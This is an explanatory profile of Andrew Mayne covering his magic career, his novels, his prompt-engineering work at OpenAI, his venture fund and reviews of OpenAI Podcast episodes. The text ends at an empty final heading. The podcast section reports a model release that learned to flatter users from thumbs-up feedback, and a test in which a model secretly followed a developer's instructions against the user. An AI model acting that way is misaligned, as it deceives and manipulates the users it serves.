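# Andrew Mayne: from magician and novelist to OpenAI science communicator and podcast host

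## Who is Andrew Mayne, and what did he do before he worked in AI?

Andrew Mayne is an American illusionist and thriller writer who joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2020 and became its science communicator in 2021. He began performing magic as a teenager, published his first book of stage illusions in 1996 and his first novels in 2011, and starred in a series on the cable channel A&E in 2014. In 2019 he swam with great white sharks for a Discovery Channel special. He later left OpenAI and founded a consultancy, Interdimensional, and in 2025 he began hosting the OpenAI Podcast, an interview show.

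At OpenAI, Mayne worked with large language models, which are AI systems, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, that have learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A prompt is the text a person gives such a model to get a response. Mayne came to this work from show business and fiction, and he told the online magazine Big Think that each of his projects had grown out of the one before.

Most accounts of Mayne's early career originate with Mayne himself, through interviews and the short biographies that conventions, podcasts and magazines publish about their guests. The accounts agree in outline, and their differences are usually over flattering details.

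### Magic

Mayne spent a summer working in a circus as a teenager, and by nineteen he was touring resorts and cruise ships with an illusion show. GrowTix's *Andrew Mayne*, a convention biography, ranks him as the second youngest illusionist ever to go on a world tour, after David Copperfield. The basis for that ranking is unclear, and the tour was the same circuit of resorts and cruise ships. He changed course at twenty-three because, he told Big Think, he disliked saying the same words on stage every night and packing up to fly out the next morning. He kept the practical skills, which he listed as carpentry, logistics and solving problems from moment to moment.

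Almost from the start, Mayne designed tricks for other performers as well as himself. In Point of Inquiry's *Andrew Mayne* (2010), a podcast interview with the linguist Karen Stollznow, he described working as a teenager out of the warehouse of Rand Woodbury, a cruise-ship magician, where they built illusions for Mayne's own show and for other acts. He later published his designs in books. *Solo-X* (1996) contains ten illusions for a performer working alone, according to the dealer Penguin Magic, and *Illusion FX* followed in 1997. Low-cost tricks became something of a speciality. Penguin Magic also sold his plans for a cabinet that can be built in an afternoon for under $60 and carried in a duffel bag, and Vanishing Inc.'s *Andrew Mayne*, another dealer's list, includes a guide to big stage effects that cost little or nothing. In 2010 Stollznow put his output at more than 40 books and DVDs,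 much of it instruction for other magicians. TWiT's *Andrew Mayne*, a podcast network's guest biography, credits him with inventing 400 effects, a figure that recurs in his publicity.

Mayne called some of these effects "shock magic". He wanted them to have the impact of a large stage illusion at the close range of street magic. In one, a pencil seems to go through the performer's face, and in another, a hand seems to go through a volunteer's chest. He told Stollznow that he used such material in nightclubs and comedy clubs because it got attention faster than standard magic, and that he left out the razor blades when the audience was children or scientists.

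He also explained why old tricks go stale. Pulling a rabbit from a top hat once impressed people because the magician borrowed the hat from someone in the audience. When men stopped wearing top hats, magicians brought their own, and the trick lost its point. In his modern version, Mayne pulled a bowling ball from a shopping bag, an object anyone might have.

Ghost Vision does the same with a phone. According to Penguin Magic, the magician borrows an unprepared camera phone, and spectators watching its display see a dark silhouette cross the room in real time. Genii (2010), a magazine for magicians, reviewed another of Mayne's effects, Event Horizon, in its April issue. Penguin Magic says that in this effect, audience members come on stage to inspect a 24-inch metal plate with a seven-inch hole in the middle.

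Mayne's consulting for other magicians is harder to confirm. His website lists David Copperfield, Penn & Teller and David Blaine as magicians he has worked for behind the scenes. Stollznow introduced him in 2010 as a consultant to Blaine and to Penn & Teller, and he told Big Think that he had worked for Penn & Teller. None of these accounts names a trick or show he contributed to, and none comes from the performers. That isn't surprising, since magicians keep their methods secret, and nothing contradicts the claim, but it still rests on Mayne's word.

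### Randi's foundation and the schools

Mayne set up a programme that used magic to teach critical thinking in public schools, with support from the James Randi Educational Foundation and the talk-show host Johnny Carson, himself an amateur magician. Randi was a stage magician famous for exposing psychics and faith healers, and his foundation promoted critical thinking about the paranormal.

Mayne told Stollznow that he took a basic science stunt or a psychological principle and presented it as a magic trick. He said pupils who would have ignored the principle wanted to know how the trick worked, and finding out taught them something about how people reason and make mistakes. He credited part of the argument to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who thought every child should learn magic at about eight because it would teach them that adults can be fooled. Mayne didn't think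 this broke the magician's code, because teaching a secret to someone who wants to learn passes on a skill, whereas telling it to someone who will never perform the trick only ruins it. He didn't tell Stollznow how many schools were involved or give evidence on whether the pupils reasoned better afterwards.

The foundation was better known for its One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge, which offered the prize to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal ability under controlled conditions. The foundation claimed more than 1,000 applicants, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge*. Nobody won, and the offer ended in 2015. Biographical notes on Mayne often describe him as the challenge's principal investigator for five years, without citing a source. The best evidence is the 2010 interview, in which Stollznow introduced him as its lead investigator for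 five years and he described cases when she asked about the job.

In one case, a teenager claimed to read with the fingertips. Mayne visited the laboratory of a scientist investigating the claim, who brought in the head of the local magic club. The magician declared that the ability was real. Mayne thought it was obviously a trick. He considered the endorsement worthless because magicians are as easy to fool as anyone else when they don't know the method, and this one had no experience with experimental procedure. Other applicants offered to work out by evening where a person had gone after leaving a known address at seven o'clock. When Mayne's side asked what would happen if the person left from somewhere the applicant didn't know, so that nobody could follow, the applicants stopped talking to them. Deliberate cheating of this kind came up "maybe just a handful of times". Most applicants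 sincerely believed in their powers.

Mayne had a running joke with Randi that he could guess a researcher's field from the claim they endorsed. If it was remote viewing, the supposed ability to see distant places with the mind, he would guess a psychologist. The psychologists he met on such cases were bad at statistics and so good at finding meaning that they could explain a subject's miss as a hit.

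Steven Novella's New England Skeptical Society ran preliminary tests for the foundation, and his account supports Mayne's description of the work. Novella (2004), in *NESS Participates in Randi Psychic Challenge*, explained that before a test, applicants had to state exactly what they could do and then agree to a protocol. One man who believed he could read minds accepted a pass mark of 25 percent. A volunteer sat across a table from him and concentrated on a common phrase, and the man wrote down what he thought it was. He got none right in 20 attempts. Novella, too, found that recent applicants were mostly self-deluded and seldom crafty. He does not mention Mayne, though, so his article doesn't establish who led the work.

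On balance, the claim is credible. Mayne did not correct it, and added detail, on a podcast of the Center for Inquiry, another skeptics' organisation, while Randi was alive and the prize was still on offer, so plenty of listeners could have objected if it were false. But the only sources are Mayne and an introduction that may have drawn on his own biography, and neither he nor Stollznow said which five years they meant. Since the foundation left the testing to others, the job probably involved screening applicants and arguing over protocols more than running trials.

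Stollznow thought well of Mayne's activism in general. In Skepchick's *AI* ("Afternoon Inquisition") column, she called him the inspiration for *What Do I Do Next?*, Daniel Loxton's guide for would-be skeptical activists. By 2010 Mayne had moved away from the combative style of the 1990s. He told her that in those days a few television producers decided how stories about psychics ended, and they preferred to leave them unresolved. Now anyone curious could find the debunking online, so he tried to be good company for believers instead. *Weird Things*, the website and podcast he made with Brian Brushwood and Justin Robert Young, was for anyone curious about mysteries. He advised activists to investigate something in person and then tell people what they had seen, which he thought far more persuasive than essays.

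### *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*

A&E gave Mayne his own series at the end of 2013. In its announcement, published as BroadwayWorld's *A&E to Premiere New Original Series DON'T TRUST ANDREW MAYNE, 1/13* (2013), the network promised a magician who would "reinvent revenge". Each half-hour episode had five small illusions and a large one in which Mayne taught somebody a lesson on behalf of a person they had wronged. The first target, according to TV Tango's *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*, was a husband who had promised to give up motorcycles when he married and hadn't. Mayne shot his motorcycle out of the sky. In another episode, he took a hobby car from a man who was spending his family's time and money on it, made it vanish, and had it reappear impaled on a street lamp 20 feet up. In Inquirer Entertainment's *Magic that makes a point* (2014), Mayne said his big tricks were always about somebody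 else's story.

The show ran for 13 episodes, from 13 January to 24 February 2014, according to epguides' *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*. A&E aired them over seven Mondays, and there was no second season. Lifetime began showing the series in the Philippines that April.

Critics mostly ignored the show. Two culture sites joked about the announcement before seeing an episode. The A.V. Club's *A&E doing a reality show about magic* imagined "doves of vengeance" and wrongly assumed that Mayne would train members of the public to take magical revenge. Bustle's *Thanks to David Blaine, a reality show about magic is coming* was wry but friendlier. Neither is a review, and Rotten Tomatoes' page for the show, *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*, lists no reviews.

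### The novels

By then Mayne had a second career. He took up fiction in his thirties and began self-publishing it in 2011, with titles such as *The Grendel's Shadow* and *Public Enemy Zero*. *Angel Killer*, about an FBI agent with a background in magic, got him noticed. It first sold independently, and HarperCollins published it in 2014. According to TWiT, it was the fifth best-selling independent novel in the United Kingdom in 2012. Writer's Digest's *Andrew Mayne* instead reports that Amazon UK ranked Mayne as that year's fifth best-selling independent author. These are different claims, and one chart can't be assumed to support both.

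*The Naturalist* (2017) was the larger success. Its hero is a computational biologist, who studies living things using data and models, and he hunts a killer much as he would track any other predator. Three sequels followed by the end of 2019. Mayne's biography says the novel spent six weeks at number one among all books on Amazon. The publisher, Thomas & Mercer, is an Amazon imprint, so the same company published the book, sold it and compiled the chart. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence of success across the whole book trade than a list drawn from many shops would be. Mayne also describes himself as a *Wall Street Journal* best-selling novelist, without saying for which book.

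The Edgar nomination is the best documented of his honours. Mystery Writers of America's *MWA Announces 2018 Edgar Award Nominations* (2018) lists *Black Fall*, a HarperCollins paperback, among six nominees for Best Paperback Original. The organisation's *MWA Announces the 2018 Edgar Award Winners* (2018), published that April, lists Anna Mazzola's *The Unseeing* as the winner. His biography also lists nominations for International Thriller Writers' Thriller Awards for *Name of the Devil* and *The Naturalist*. The entertainment press repeats the nomination for *The Naturalist* and dates it to 2019.

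That report comes from ComingSoon's *ABC Teams With CSI Veterans on New Crime Series Adaptation*, which followed a June 2026 *Variety* story on plans to turn *The Naturalist* into a television series. Andrew Karlsruher, who worked on *MacGyver* and *CSI: Cyber*, is writing it with Danny Cannon, who directed the original *CSI* pilot. They plan a procedural in which the biologist has mysteries of his own and treats each case as a study of himself. ABC had the project in active development, the stage at which a network pays for scripts but has not yet committed to filming, with no release date. As of early December 2026, the network does not appear to have announced a pilot or a series order. Around the time *The Naturalist* came out, Writer's Digest reported that Mayne's *Angel Killer* was also in development for television, at Twentieth Century Fox and Temple Hill Entertainment, but nine years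 later ComingSoon mentions it only as a book.

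## How did he come to join OpenAI, and what did he do there?

Mayne got into AI through *Andrew Mayne: Ghost Diver*, the 2019 shark special for which he designed an underwater suit meant to hide him from great whites. He described the project in June 2022 on the writer Joanna Penn's podcast, The Creative Penn. Great whites are ambush hunters that can tell where a diver is looking, so he thought of building a system that would watch in every direction and use image recognition to warn him of a shark behind him.

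He started as a novice, working from tutorials and open-source code. Shark scientists told him that a great white sees the outline of a diving cage and not the person inside it, which reminded him of how computer vision programs detect edges. He reasoned that an animal with rich senses and a relatively small brain has to simplify what it senses before it can decide anything, and he came to see AI as the same kind of optimisation. He later built small neural networks, programs that learn statistical patterns from examples. One generated images, and he was pleased when a result looked a bit like a goat. According to the biography on his website, he also made AI models based on sharks and used them in a virtual-reality simulator to train people to deal with the animals.

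Mayne never took a computer science course. He recalls in *Why I Didn't Launch AI Channels* that he learned to program from online classes on Udemy and a series called "30 Days of Ruby". In a 2023 talk to OpenAI's online community, which the company published that year as *AI Literacy*, he also singled out Jeremy Howard's fast.ai course for credit.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, in February 2019. Mayne replied on Twitter, asking if it had any advice for "a soon-to-be out-of-work novelist". He then read every sample of the model's writing that OpenAI released, according to his essay *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*. One was a news article about unicorns in the Andes, which stayed coherent for several hundred words before it described the unicorns as having two horns. The opening convinced him that a larger model could be important. The second horn interested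 him just as much, because it showed where the model's text became inconsistent. He thinks small models are good to study because larger models often have the same faults, but they're harder to see.

Mayne has given two explanations of why OpenAI invited him to test GPT-3 in 2020. In the essay, he says somebody at the company had heard him talking about GPT-2 when few outsiders cared about it. He told Penn that OpenAI invited him as a creative person, knowing he was a writer but not how interested he was in AI. Both can be true, though the second makes the invitation sound less like a reward for expertise. He also says that plenty of people were invited.

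### AI Channels and the job offer

With his early access Mayne built AI Channels, an app in which different bots, each with its own conversation, handled different tasks, such as playing games, searching the web or chatting. GPT-3 could handle only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Long conversations would not fit, so the app stored facts and inserted the relevant ones into later prompts. It also used a small, cheap step to work out what the user wanted before passing the request to a larger one.

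OpenAI featured the app when it opened the GPT-3 API to outside programmers in June 2020, and its co-founder Greg Brockman was among those who asked Mayne whether he would release it. He decided against it. Responses were slow, and GPT-3 cost about six cents per 1,000 tokens, counting both text sent and text returned. That price was fine for a news organisation summarising an 800-word article, but a user who got through a million tokens would have cost him $60, and he could not find a subscription price or a free tier that worked. He also knew hardly any programmers and had little interest in chatbots for lonely people, which seemed the obvious market.

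Meanwhile he had been showing OpenAI's API team what GPT-3 could do, including which abilities were reliable and which were illusions. The team began asking him questions because its business customers wanted to know what to use the model for. Mayne thought he understood prompting better than almost anyone and considered keeping his methods for a company of his own, but he shared them, and some of his write-ups became part of the GPT-3 documentation. OpenAI then offered him a job. He joined in the summer of 2020 as an engineer on the Applied team, with the title "Member of Technical Staff" and the speciality "Creative Applications". This account of the hiring is his own.

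### Writing prompts in 2020 and 2021

OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 to continue text, not to follow instructions. Anyone who wanted a blog post had to write the beginning of one and let the model continue it. Writing a good prompt meant guessing what kind of document would naturally contain the answer.

Mayne's *GPT Demo Set List* includes a good example. He wanted a simple explanation of a long encyclopaedia passage about Jupiter. Above the passage, he wrote that his second grader had asked what it meant. Below it, he wrote "I rephrased it for him, in plain language a second grader can understand:" and left GPT-3 to continue. The most natural continuation of that story is a simple explanation. Without the story, GPT-3 could easily have continued with more encyclopaedia text.

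Another method was few-shot prompting, which means showing the model several finished examples. In *Early Sentence-to-Email Prompts*, Mayne reprints a prompt from 2020 that pairs one-line instructions with complete emails. "Thank John for the book" is followed by a friendly thank-you note, and an instruction to bill a client $500 is followed by a formal invoice message. Given a new instruction in the same format, GPT-3 would write the matching email. OpenAI put a version in the documentation at launch. Mayne thinks he came up with the idea but isn't sure. He is happy for anyone else to take the credit, because people now use AI to expand a sentence into an email and then to condense the email back into a sentence.

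Mayne used his blog posts from the period partly to argue that people were using too many examples. In "The GPT-3 Zero Shot approach", he wrote that GPT-3 needed none for many tasks because it already understood what the user wanted. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) provided independent support in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, where they found that prompts without examples could significantly outperform few-shot prompts on GPT-3. They suggested that in such cases the examples had mostly been helping the model locate a task it had already learned. Examples were still useful, and Mayne's own email prompt depended on them.

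"Advanced Prompt Design for GPT-3" promised to make a prompt "20x more efficient" by explaining the task once and then listing many inputs, instead of the usual practice of repeating the explanation with each input. If the explanation takes 200 tokens and each input takes 20, twenty separate requests would use 4,400 prompt tokens, while a single request with all twenty inputs would use 600. That cuts the number of requests by a factor of twenty but the number of tokens by a factor of only about seven, and OpenAI charged by the token. To cut the cost twentyfold, the explanation would have to be much longer than the inputs.

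In "How large is GPT-3's short term memory?", Mayne reported that the model could recall details from a 1,500-word article, repeat passages of it verbatim, and reproduce more than 250 items from a list. Memory here means the text within a single request, since the model kept nothing between requests. The limit was 2,000 tokens, or about 1,600 words by Mayne's rule of thumb, so the article nearly filled the available space.

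The best example of what a better prompt could do is one Mayne worked through for Penn. The naive prompt is just the question "How many fish live in a wallet?", and GPT-3 might well answer with a number. Mayne compared this to slipping the question under a stranger's door, where the stranger might shrug and write "one". In the text GPT-3 learned from, an answer usually follows a question, and nothing in the prompt suggests that this question is different.

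Mayne's version starts by instructing GPT-3 to answer the question if it makes sense and to say "illogical" if it doesn't. The word "Question", the question itself and the word "Answer" follow. GPT-3 was now more likely to reply that the question was illogical, because the instruction made this otherwise odd reply one of the expected continuations. Mayne then asked how much money he had in his wallet if he had $5 in it, and the model replied that he had $5, which showed that the prompt didn't make GPT-3 call every question illogical. He gave Penn no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

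Other people were writing similar prompts. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) noted one from a user called rictic that also told GPT-3 how to handle nonsense questions.

Mayne used the same idea to keep a chatbot on its subject. His Musicbot prompt had GPT-3 write whether each question was about music before replying. If it wasn't, as when a user asked whether Frank Sinatra was an astronaut, the bot said it could only answer questions about music. The extra line made it harder to trick the bot into unrelated work. Mayne has said that teaching magic tricks helped him write prompts, according to the notes for his episode of the podcast Around the Prompt. The notes emphasize knowing the result one wants and breaking a complex task into steps.

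Most of this is no longer necessary. OpenAI later trained its models on examples of good responses and on people's judgements of their output, and these "instruct" models could follow a plain request. In 2023 Mayne recalled the workarounds he had once needed to get an airport code from GPT-3, which by then he could get just by asking. In his online guide to prompting, he now advises describing the finished product and how to tell whether it is right.

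### Was he the "original prompt engineer"?

Mayne used this title for himself in the 2023 talk, and his website calls him both OpenAI's "original" and its "first" prompt engineer. The conference FreedomFest repeated "first" in its 2025 biography of him, but in 2026 it called him "one of the company's first prompt engineers". In December 2023, the host of Multimodal (2023), a podcast about AI models, had already asked whether Mayne was "basically one of the earliest".

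The claim is hard to test because "prompt engineer" described his work but was not his job title. In 2023, the Independent on Saturday's *Have you heard of an AI whisperer* profiled Riley Goodside of the start-up Scale AI and listed prompt engineer among the field's "newest and strangest jobs". Mayne was already doing that work at OpenAI more than two years earlier. He can't have been the first person there to write prompts for GPT-3, since the researchers who built it needed prompts to test it. He may well have been the first person OpenAI hired mainly to write them, but that rests on his account, so "one of the first" is safer.

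There is better outside evidence that he was good at prompting. In August 2022, Willison linked to Mayne's post about building games and apps with a newer OpenAI model using only written descriptions, and called it "a deeply sophisticated example" of prompting.

The biographies also differ over his part in developing the models. FreedomFest's 2025 text credited him with "a key role in developing" GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. His Apple TV biography more precisely credits him as a contributor to GPT-4 for "novel capability discovery", which means finding out what the model could do. That fits everything else he has described doing at OpenAI. Mayne writes that he was "a tiny part of a bigger team".

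### Science communicator

Mayne was explaining GPT-3 to reporters, politicians and board members well before it became his job. He used a fixed sequence of prompts, and later realised that he had recreated a magician's set list. He began with the opening of the Gettysburg Address converted into token numbers, to show that the model processed numbers rather than words. Later in the routine, he asked for an essay comparing *Stranger Things* with Stephen King's *It*, because many people assumed GPT-3 was a database that looked up existing text. Another favourite was Marv, a chatbot that answered correctly but grudgingly. GPT-3 itself wrote Marv's definition of a stealth jet, "It's a jet that's stealthy."

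In 2021 Steve Dowling, a former Apple executive who was then running OpenAI's communications, created the job of science communicator, and Mayne took it. At the end of August 2023, Mayne described the work in the Forum talk he shared with Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. He said Dowling created the job because the company was moving too fast to wait for the press and schools to catch up.

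Part of Mayne's job was to give background briefings to reporters and policymakers. If a reporter wanted to know what a transformer is (the type of neural network behind GPT-3), he would explain it so that the reporter could explain it to readers. When representatives of other countries visited, OpenAI preferred to have them talk directly to its scientists rather than to a spokesperson.

He also made videos, including one on the image generator DALL-E that had to explain how a neural network connects words with pictures. He considered it a success because news outlets kept reusing its graphics. This suggests that journalists found them useful, but doesn't show whether their audiences understood the idea. A more technical video covered a method for moderating online content with GPT-4. A person writes a policy on what to allow, GPT-4 applies it to examples, and the team compares its judgements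 with human ones and revises the policy. Mayne wanted the public to see the steps because he expected the method to be widely used.

To learn, he relied on an internal channel called "Explain Like I'm Five", where staff could ask anything, anonymously if they wished. He told new colleagues in departments such as finance and human resources to send him any term they didn't understand, since he probably had the same question.

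An audience member from Taiwan asked how to simplify AI without becoming inaccurate. Mayne's test was whether the listener could still make an informed decision. He gave the example of calling an AI system a "prediction machine". Someone who has heard this will see a wrong answer as one of several probable ones, not as a sign that the system is broken, and will know to ask again or supply more information. He added that an explanation mustn't deceive people by making AI sound perfect, and that he wanted them "to read the label before they use it".

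It's a good test, and more demanding than asking whether people enjoyed the explanation, but his example meets only part of it. Brundage had pointed out earlier in the session that AI errors can be subtle enough for experts to miss, and someone who hasn't noticed a mistake has no reason to ask again. A listener also needs to know when to check an answer that looks right. Mayne was cautious about this in practice. When a group he worked with wanted to publicise GPT-4's medical uses, he told them to consult more medical experts first, because he feared that problems discovered later would stop the whole effort.

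### The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022. Mayne recalled that staff joked about their own name for it, a "low-key research preview". The underlying model was about as capable as one the company already had. He said OpenAI underestimated the effect of using human feedback to make the model easier to use and then putting it in a chat interface. Mayne had built a chat app on GPT-3 two years earlier, and he said he had not foreseen the effect either.

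Lenny Bogdonoff, another former employee, remembers something similar. He worked on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project with the chat interface that ChatGPT later adopted. *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026), a New Savanna blog post, quotes him as writing that "most of us didn't register its significance" compared with the other interfaces the company was trying.

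OpenAI was more deliberate with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Staff had begun testing it the previous summer, and Mayne recalls that one of the first things they tried was the word game Wordle. The model was surprisingly bad at it because it processes tokens, not individual letters. Mayne put each letter in its own brackets so that the model could keep track of them. He told the Forum that the company spent six months testing GPT-4 and working out how to explain it. OpenAI's announcement, which Willison (2023) quotes, also gives six months, but for "iteratively aligning" the model, meaning adjusting its behaviour in response to what testers found.

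### Leaving OpenAI

Mayne was still science communicator at the end of August 2023 but had left by 6 December, when Multimodal published a three-hour interview with him. The host introduced him as "ex-OpenAI" and asked why he had left to start a consulting practice. He said he wanted more time to experiment with the technology and to help other founders use it. Mayne writes that he spent four years at the company, but the period from the summer of 2020 to December 2023 is at most about three and a half years.

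## What has he done since leaving OpenAI, and what ties him to it now?

Mayne has since added a podcast and a venture fund to his consulting practice. He draws on his time at OpenAI in all three, and OpenAI publishes the podcast.

### Interdimensional

Mayne founded the consultancy, Interdimensional, which appears to be the practice he was setting up when he spoke to Multimodal in December 2023. It helps teams at organisations that already have access to AI tools make lasting use of them. He also gives keynote talks on the same subject, which clients book through the talent agency CAA. One talk offers "an insider's perspective" on the next decade of AI, and in another he tells how he became OpenAI's first prompt engineer.

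On his speaking page, Andrew Mayne names eleven organisations whose teams he has helped adopt AI, including Microsoft, John Deere, Deloitte and OpenAI. He doesn't say what he did for any of them or when. OpenAI's inclusion is especially hard to interpret because the sentence covers both his work as founder of Interdimensional and his work as host of the podcast. He may have trained OpenAI staff, or he may just be counting the show. Either way, he presents his former employer as an organisation he now works with.

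### Zero Shot

Mayne founded Zero Shot, a venture fund that buys small stakes in very young companies, with Evan Morikawa and Shawn Jain, who also came from OpenAI. Brett Rounsaville and the venture capitalist Kelly Kovacs joined them as partners. The fund's name is also the term for prompting a model without examples, which Mayne promoted for GPT-3.

TechCrunch reported on 6 April 2026 that the partners wanted to raise $100 million and had closed on the first $20 million. Investor databases have since used the larger figure. Venture Capital Archive calls Zero Shot a $100 million fund, and F4 Fund's *Zero Shot Fund Research* gives $100 million as the amount it manages. If TechCrunch was right, that was still the target in April. The databases also disagree about how much the fund invests per company. F4 Fund gives a range of $500,000 to $3 million, and Venture Capital Archive gives $250,000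 to $1.5 million. According to F4 Fund, Zero Shot usually joins rounds led by other investors. Its interests include robotics, energy, automation, education, AI security and biology.

The partners won't back "vibe coding" platforms, which let people build software by describing it in ordinary language, because they expect the companies that make the underlying models to put such platforms out of business. They avoid digital twins, which are computer replicas of real objects, processes or people, because they think language models already solve the same problems. They also turn down companies that collect video for training robots, apparently video filmed from the point of view of the person doing a task.

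The argument about vibe coding is the stronger of the two. OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex, so a start-up that builds a coding product on OpenAI's models has to compete with its supplier. The objection to digital twins depends on what the twin copies. A language model could plausibly stand in for a typical customer in a product test, but it is a less obvious substitute for an engineer's simulation of a particular turbine, which has to match that turbine's measurements.

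F4 Fund describes the partners' advantage as "deep OpenAI insider knowledge", which they use to find where the market is wrong about AI's direction. Mayne's other job, interviewing the people who build OpenAI's models, is therefore relevant to his work at the fund.

### The OpenAI Podcast

OpenAI launched its podcast on 18 June 2025 with a 40-minute interview with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive (OpenAI, 2025). Four more episodes followed at roughly two-week intervals that summer, on ChatGPT, the economy, education and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The format has hardly changed since. Mayne interviews one to three guests, usually for 35 minutes to an hour, and asks how they came to their work, how a product or method functions and what they expect next.

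In a later episode, two engineers explain Multipath Reliable Connection, a protocol that keeps data moving between a supercomputer's chips when part of the network fails. OpenAI developed it with five other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. In another episode, three researchers describe how a general-purpose model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and how they checked the proof. Other later episodes cover healthcare, biology, image generation and motor racing.

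The guests are much less varied. Of the 22 people who appeared in Episodes 11 to 22, 20 worked for OpenAI. The exceptions were Vinod Khosla, founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, who appeared with OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Chase Holden, who used ChatGPT and Codex to build a racing-data company. Neither was likely to criticize AI or OpenAI.

#### Sam Altman, June 2025

The launch episode, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what's next*, quickly covered a dozen subjects, from looking after a baby with ChatGPT's help to the design of new computing devices. Mayne spoke as an enthusiastic user. He said that Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web, failed less often since OpenAI had moved it to a newer model. He also praised Deep Research, which follows leads from source to source and writes a report.

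Some of the subjects were contentious. The New York Times was suing OpenAI and had asked it to keep user data for longer than the usual 30 days. Altman called this a "crazy overreach" and said he hoped it would start a wider discussion of privacy. He also said he was disappointed by Elon Musk's attempts to derail Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre programme. Nobody from the newspaper or Musk's side was there to respond, so listeners heard only OpenAI's account of both disputes.

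Altman found it interesting that people trust ChatGPT so much when AI makes things up. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said. Barchart's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Shocked 'People Have a High Degree of Trust'* (2025) was a news story about the remark. Altman was also wary of advertising, though he didn't rule it out. He thought changing the model's answers in return for payment could destroy users' trust, and he preferred ads outside the answers or a flat fee on purchases.

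Eight months later, the show returned to the subject because OpenAI had begun testing ads. According to OpenAI, Asad Awan, one of its advertising leads, said in Episode 13 that ads would stay separate from the model's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. That is consistent with what Altman had said he could accept. The episode's chapter on scepticism about ads lasts just under three minutes.

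#### Nick Turley and Mark Chen, July 2025

The second episode is a good example of how Mayne works, because he and his guests had lived through the same events. OpenAI (2025) released it on 1 July, and the guests were Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Chen, the chief research officer. Mayne asked whether everyone at the company had thought ChatGPT was ready to launch, and Chen said no. The night before the launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever had put ten hard questions to the model, and as Chen remembered it, only about five of the answers were acceptable. Earlier, Mayne had recalled Altman telling the staff Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

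He also asked what had gone wrong with an embarrassing release earlier that year, a version of OpenAI's model that flattered users absurdly. When Chen began to talk about reward models and reinforcement learning, Mayne asked for a simple example. Chen explained that when users give an answer a thumbs up, OpenAI trains the model to produce more answers of that kind. People like praise, so if the company gives this signal too much weight, the model learns to flatter them.

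These questions were useful, and many listeners would have been lost without them. But Chen then said that OpenAI had caught the problem fairly early and taken it as seriously as it should. He also said that a small fraction of heavy users had flagged it, which means it had already reached the public. Mayne didn't ask why testing before the release had missed it, but added that a colleague had published an explanation within about 48 hours.

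Mayne then asked a harder question about how OpenAI weighs pleasing people against being useful to them, noting that social media companies make money from the time people spend looking at ads. Turley replied that a better ChatGPT should often take less of a person's time, so OpenAI didn't aim to increase time spent and looked at whether people were still coming back months later. He thought this gave the company the right incentives.

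But people also return to things that flatter them, so a high return rate doesn't show whether an assistant is useful or merely ingratiating. Altman had told Mayne two weeks earlier that he might accept advertising, which would create the incentive Mayne had just described. Mayne then moved on to political bias.

There Mayne more or less answered the charge of bias himself. He said he had always argued that a model trained on corporate language, news and academic writing would lean the way those sources do, and that the first version of Musk's Grok had done the same. Chen was less defensive, saying that it was bad to downplay such concerns and that OpenAI had to measure bias and keep the model's default behaviour near the centre.

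Mayne often said "we" when he talked about OpenAI's past. He also told Turley, "I'm always in Slack telling you things", referring to the workplace messaging app. He may have been joking about the old days, since they were discussing the 2022 launch. If he meant it literally, he still had access to some of the company's internal discussions a year and a half after he left.

#### Jason Wolfe, March 2026

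In OpenAI's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), Mayne interviewed a researcher on the company's alignment team, which works on making models behave as people intend. The Model Spec is a public document of about 100 pages that describes how OpenAI wants its models to act. Mayne mostly asked questions a newcomer would ask, such as how the spec works in practice, where people can read it, and how its contents get into the model.

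Wolfe answered the last of these by saying that OpenAI trains some models directly on policies that overlap with the Spec, but that researchers often change the training first and then check that the Spec still describes what they want.

Wolfe then explained the "chain of command", the rule for handling conflicting instructions. OpenAI's instructions generally come before those of a developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's come before the user's. But each policy in the Spec has its own level of authority. OpenAI gives as many policies as it can less authority than the user, so a user who dislikes the default tone, for example, can change it. It keeps the top level for a few safety rules that nobody can override.

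Wolfe told Mayne that if someone asks whether Santa Claus is real, the model should be a little vague in case a child is asking. Mayne said that a rule against ever lying seemed like a very good one, and asked whether the model was supposed to evade the truth. Wolfe said that OpenAI had once allowed white lies but had since ruled them out. He then described a worse conflict. Earlier versions of the Spec told models to follow a developer's instructions and also to keep them confidential. In controlled tests, though not in public use, OpenAI saw that a model might secretly carry out the developer's instructions when they conflicted with what the user wanted. The company then revised the Spec so that honesty ranks above confidentiality.

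Mayne joked that this would have saved the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* a lot of trouble. He asked how OpenAI handles gaps between the Spec and a model's behavior, and Wolfe said the company's own tests showed the models following the Spec more closely over time. Mayne didn't ask how often they still fail, or question Wolfe's statement that the models are very honest in their chain of thought, the working they write out before an answer. Wolfe studies deception by AI models and relies on that working to detect it, so it would have been worth asking how he knows it is honest.

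Mayne's largest omission came near the end, when he did not ask Wolfe what happens if protecting OpenAI's own standing conflicts with a user's interests. Wolfe had listed OpenAI's three goals in releasing models, which are to empower users and developers, to protect society from serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". He compared these to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which a robot must obey people, avoid harming them and protect itself. In this comparison, the company's standing takes the place of the robot's survival. Mayne replied that Asimov later had to add another law, then asked whether AI had helped to write the Spec.

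#### Tejal Patwardhan, June 2026

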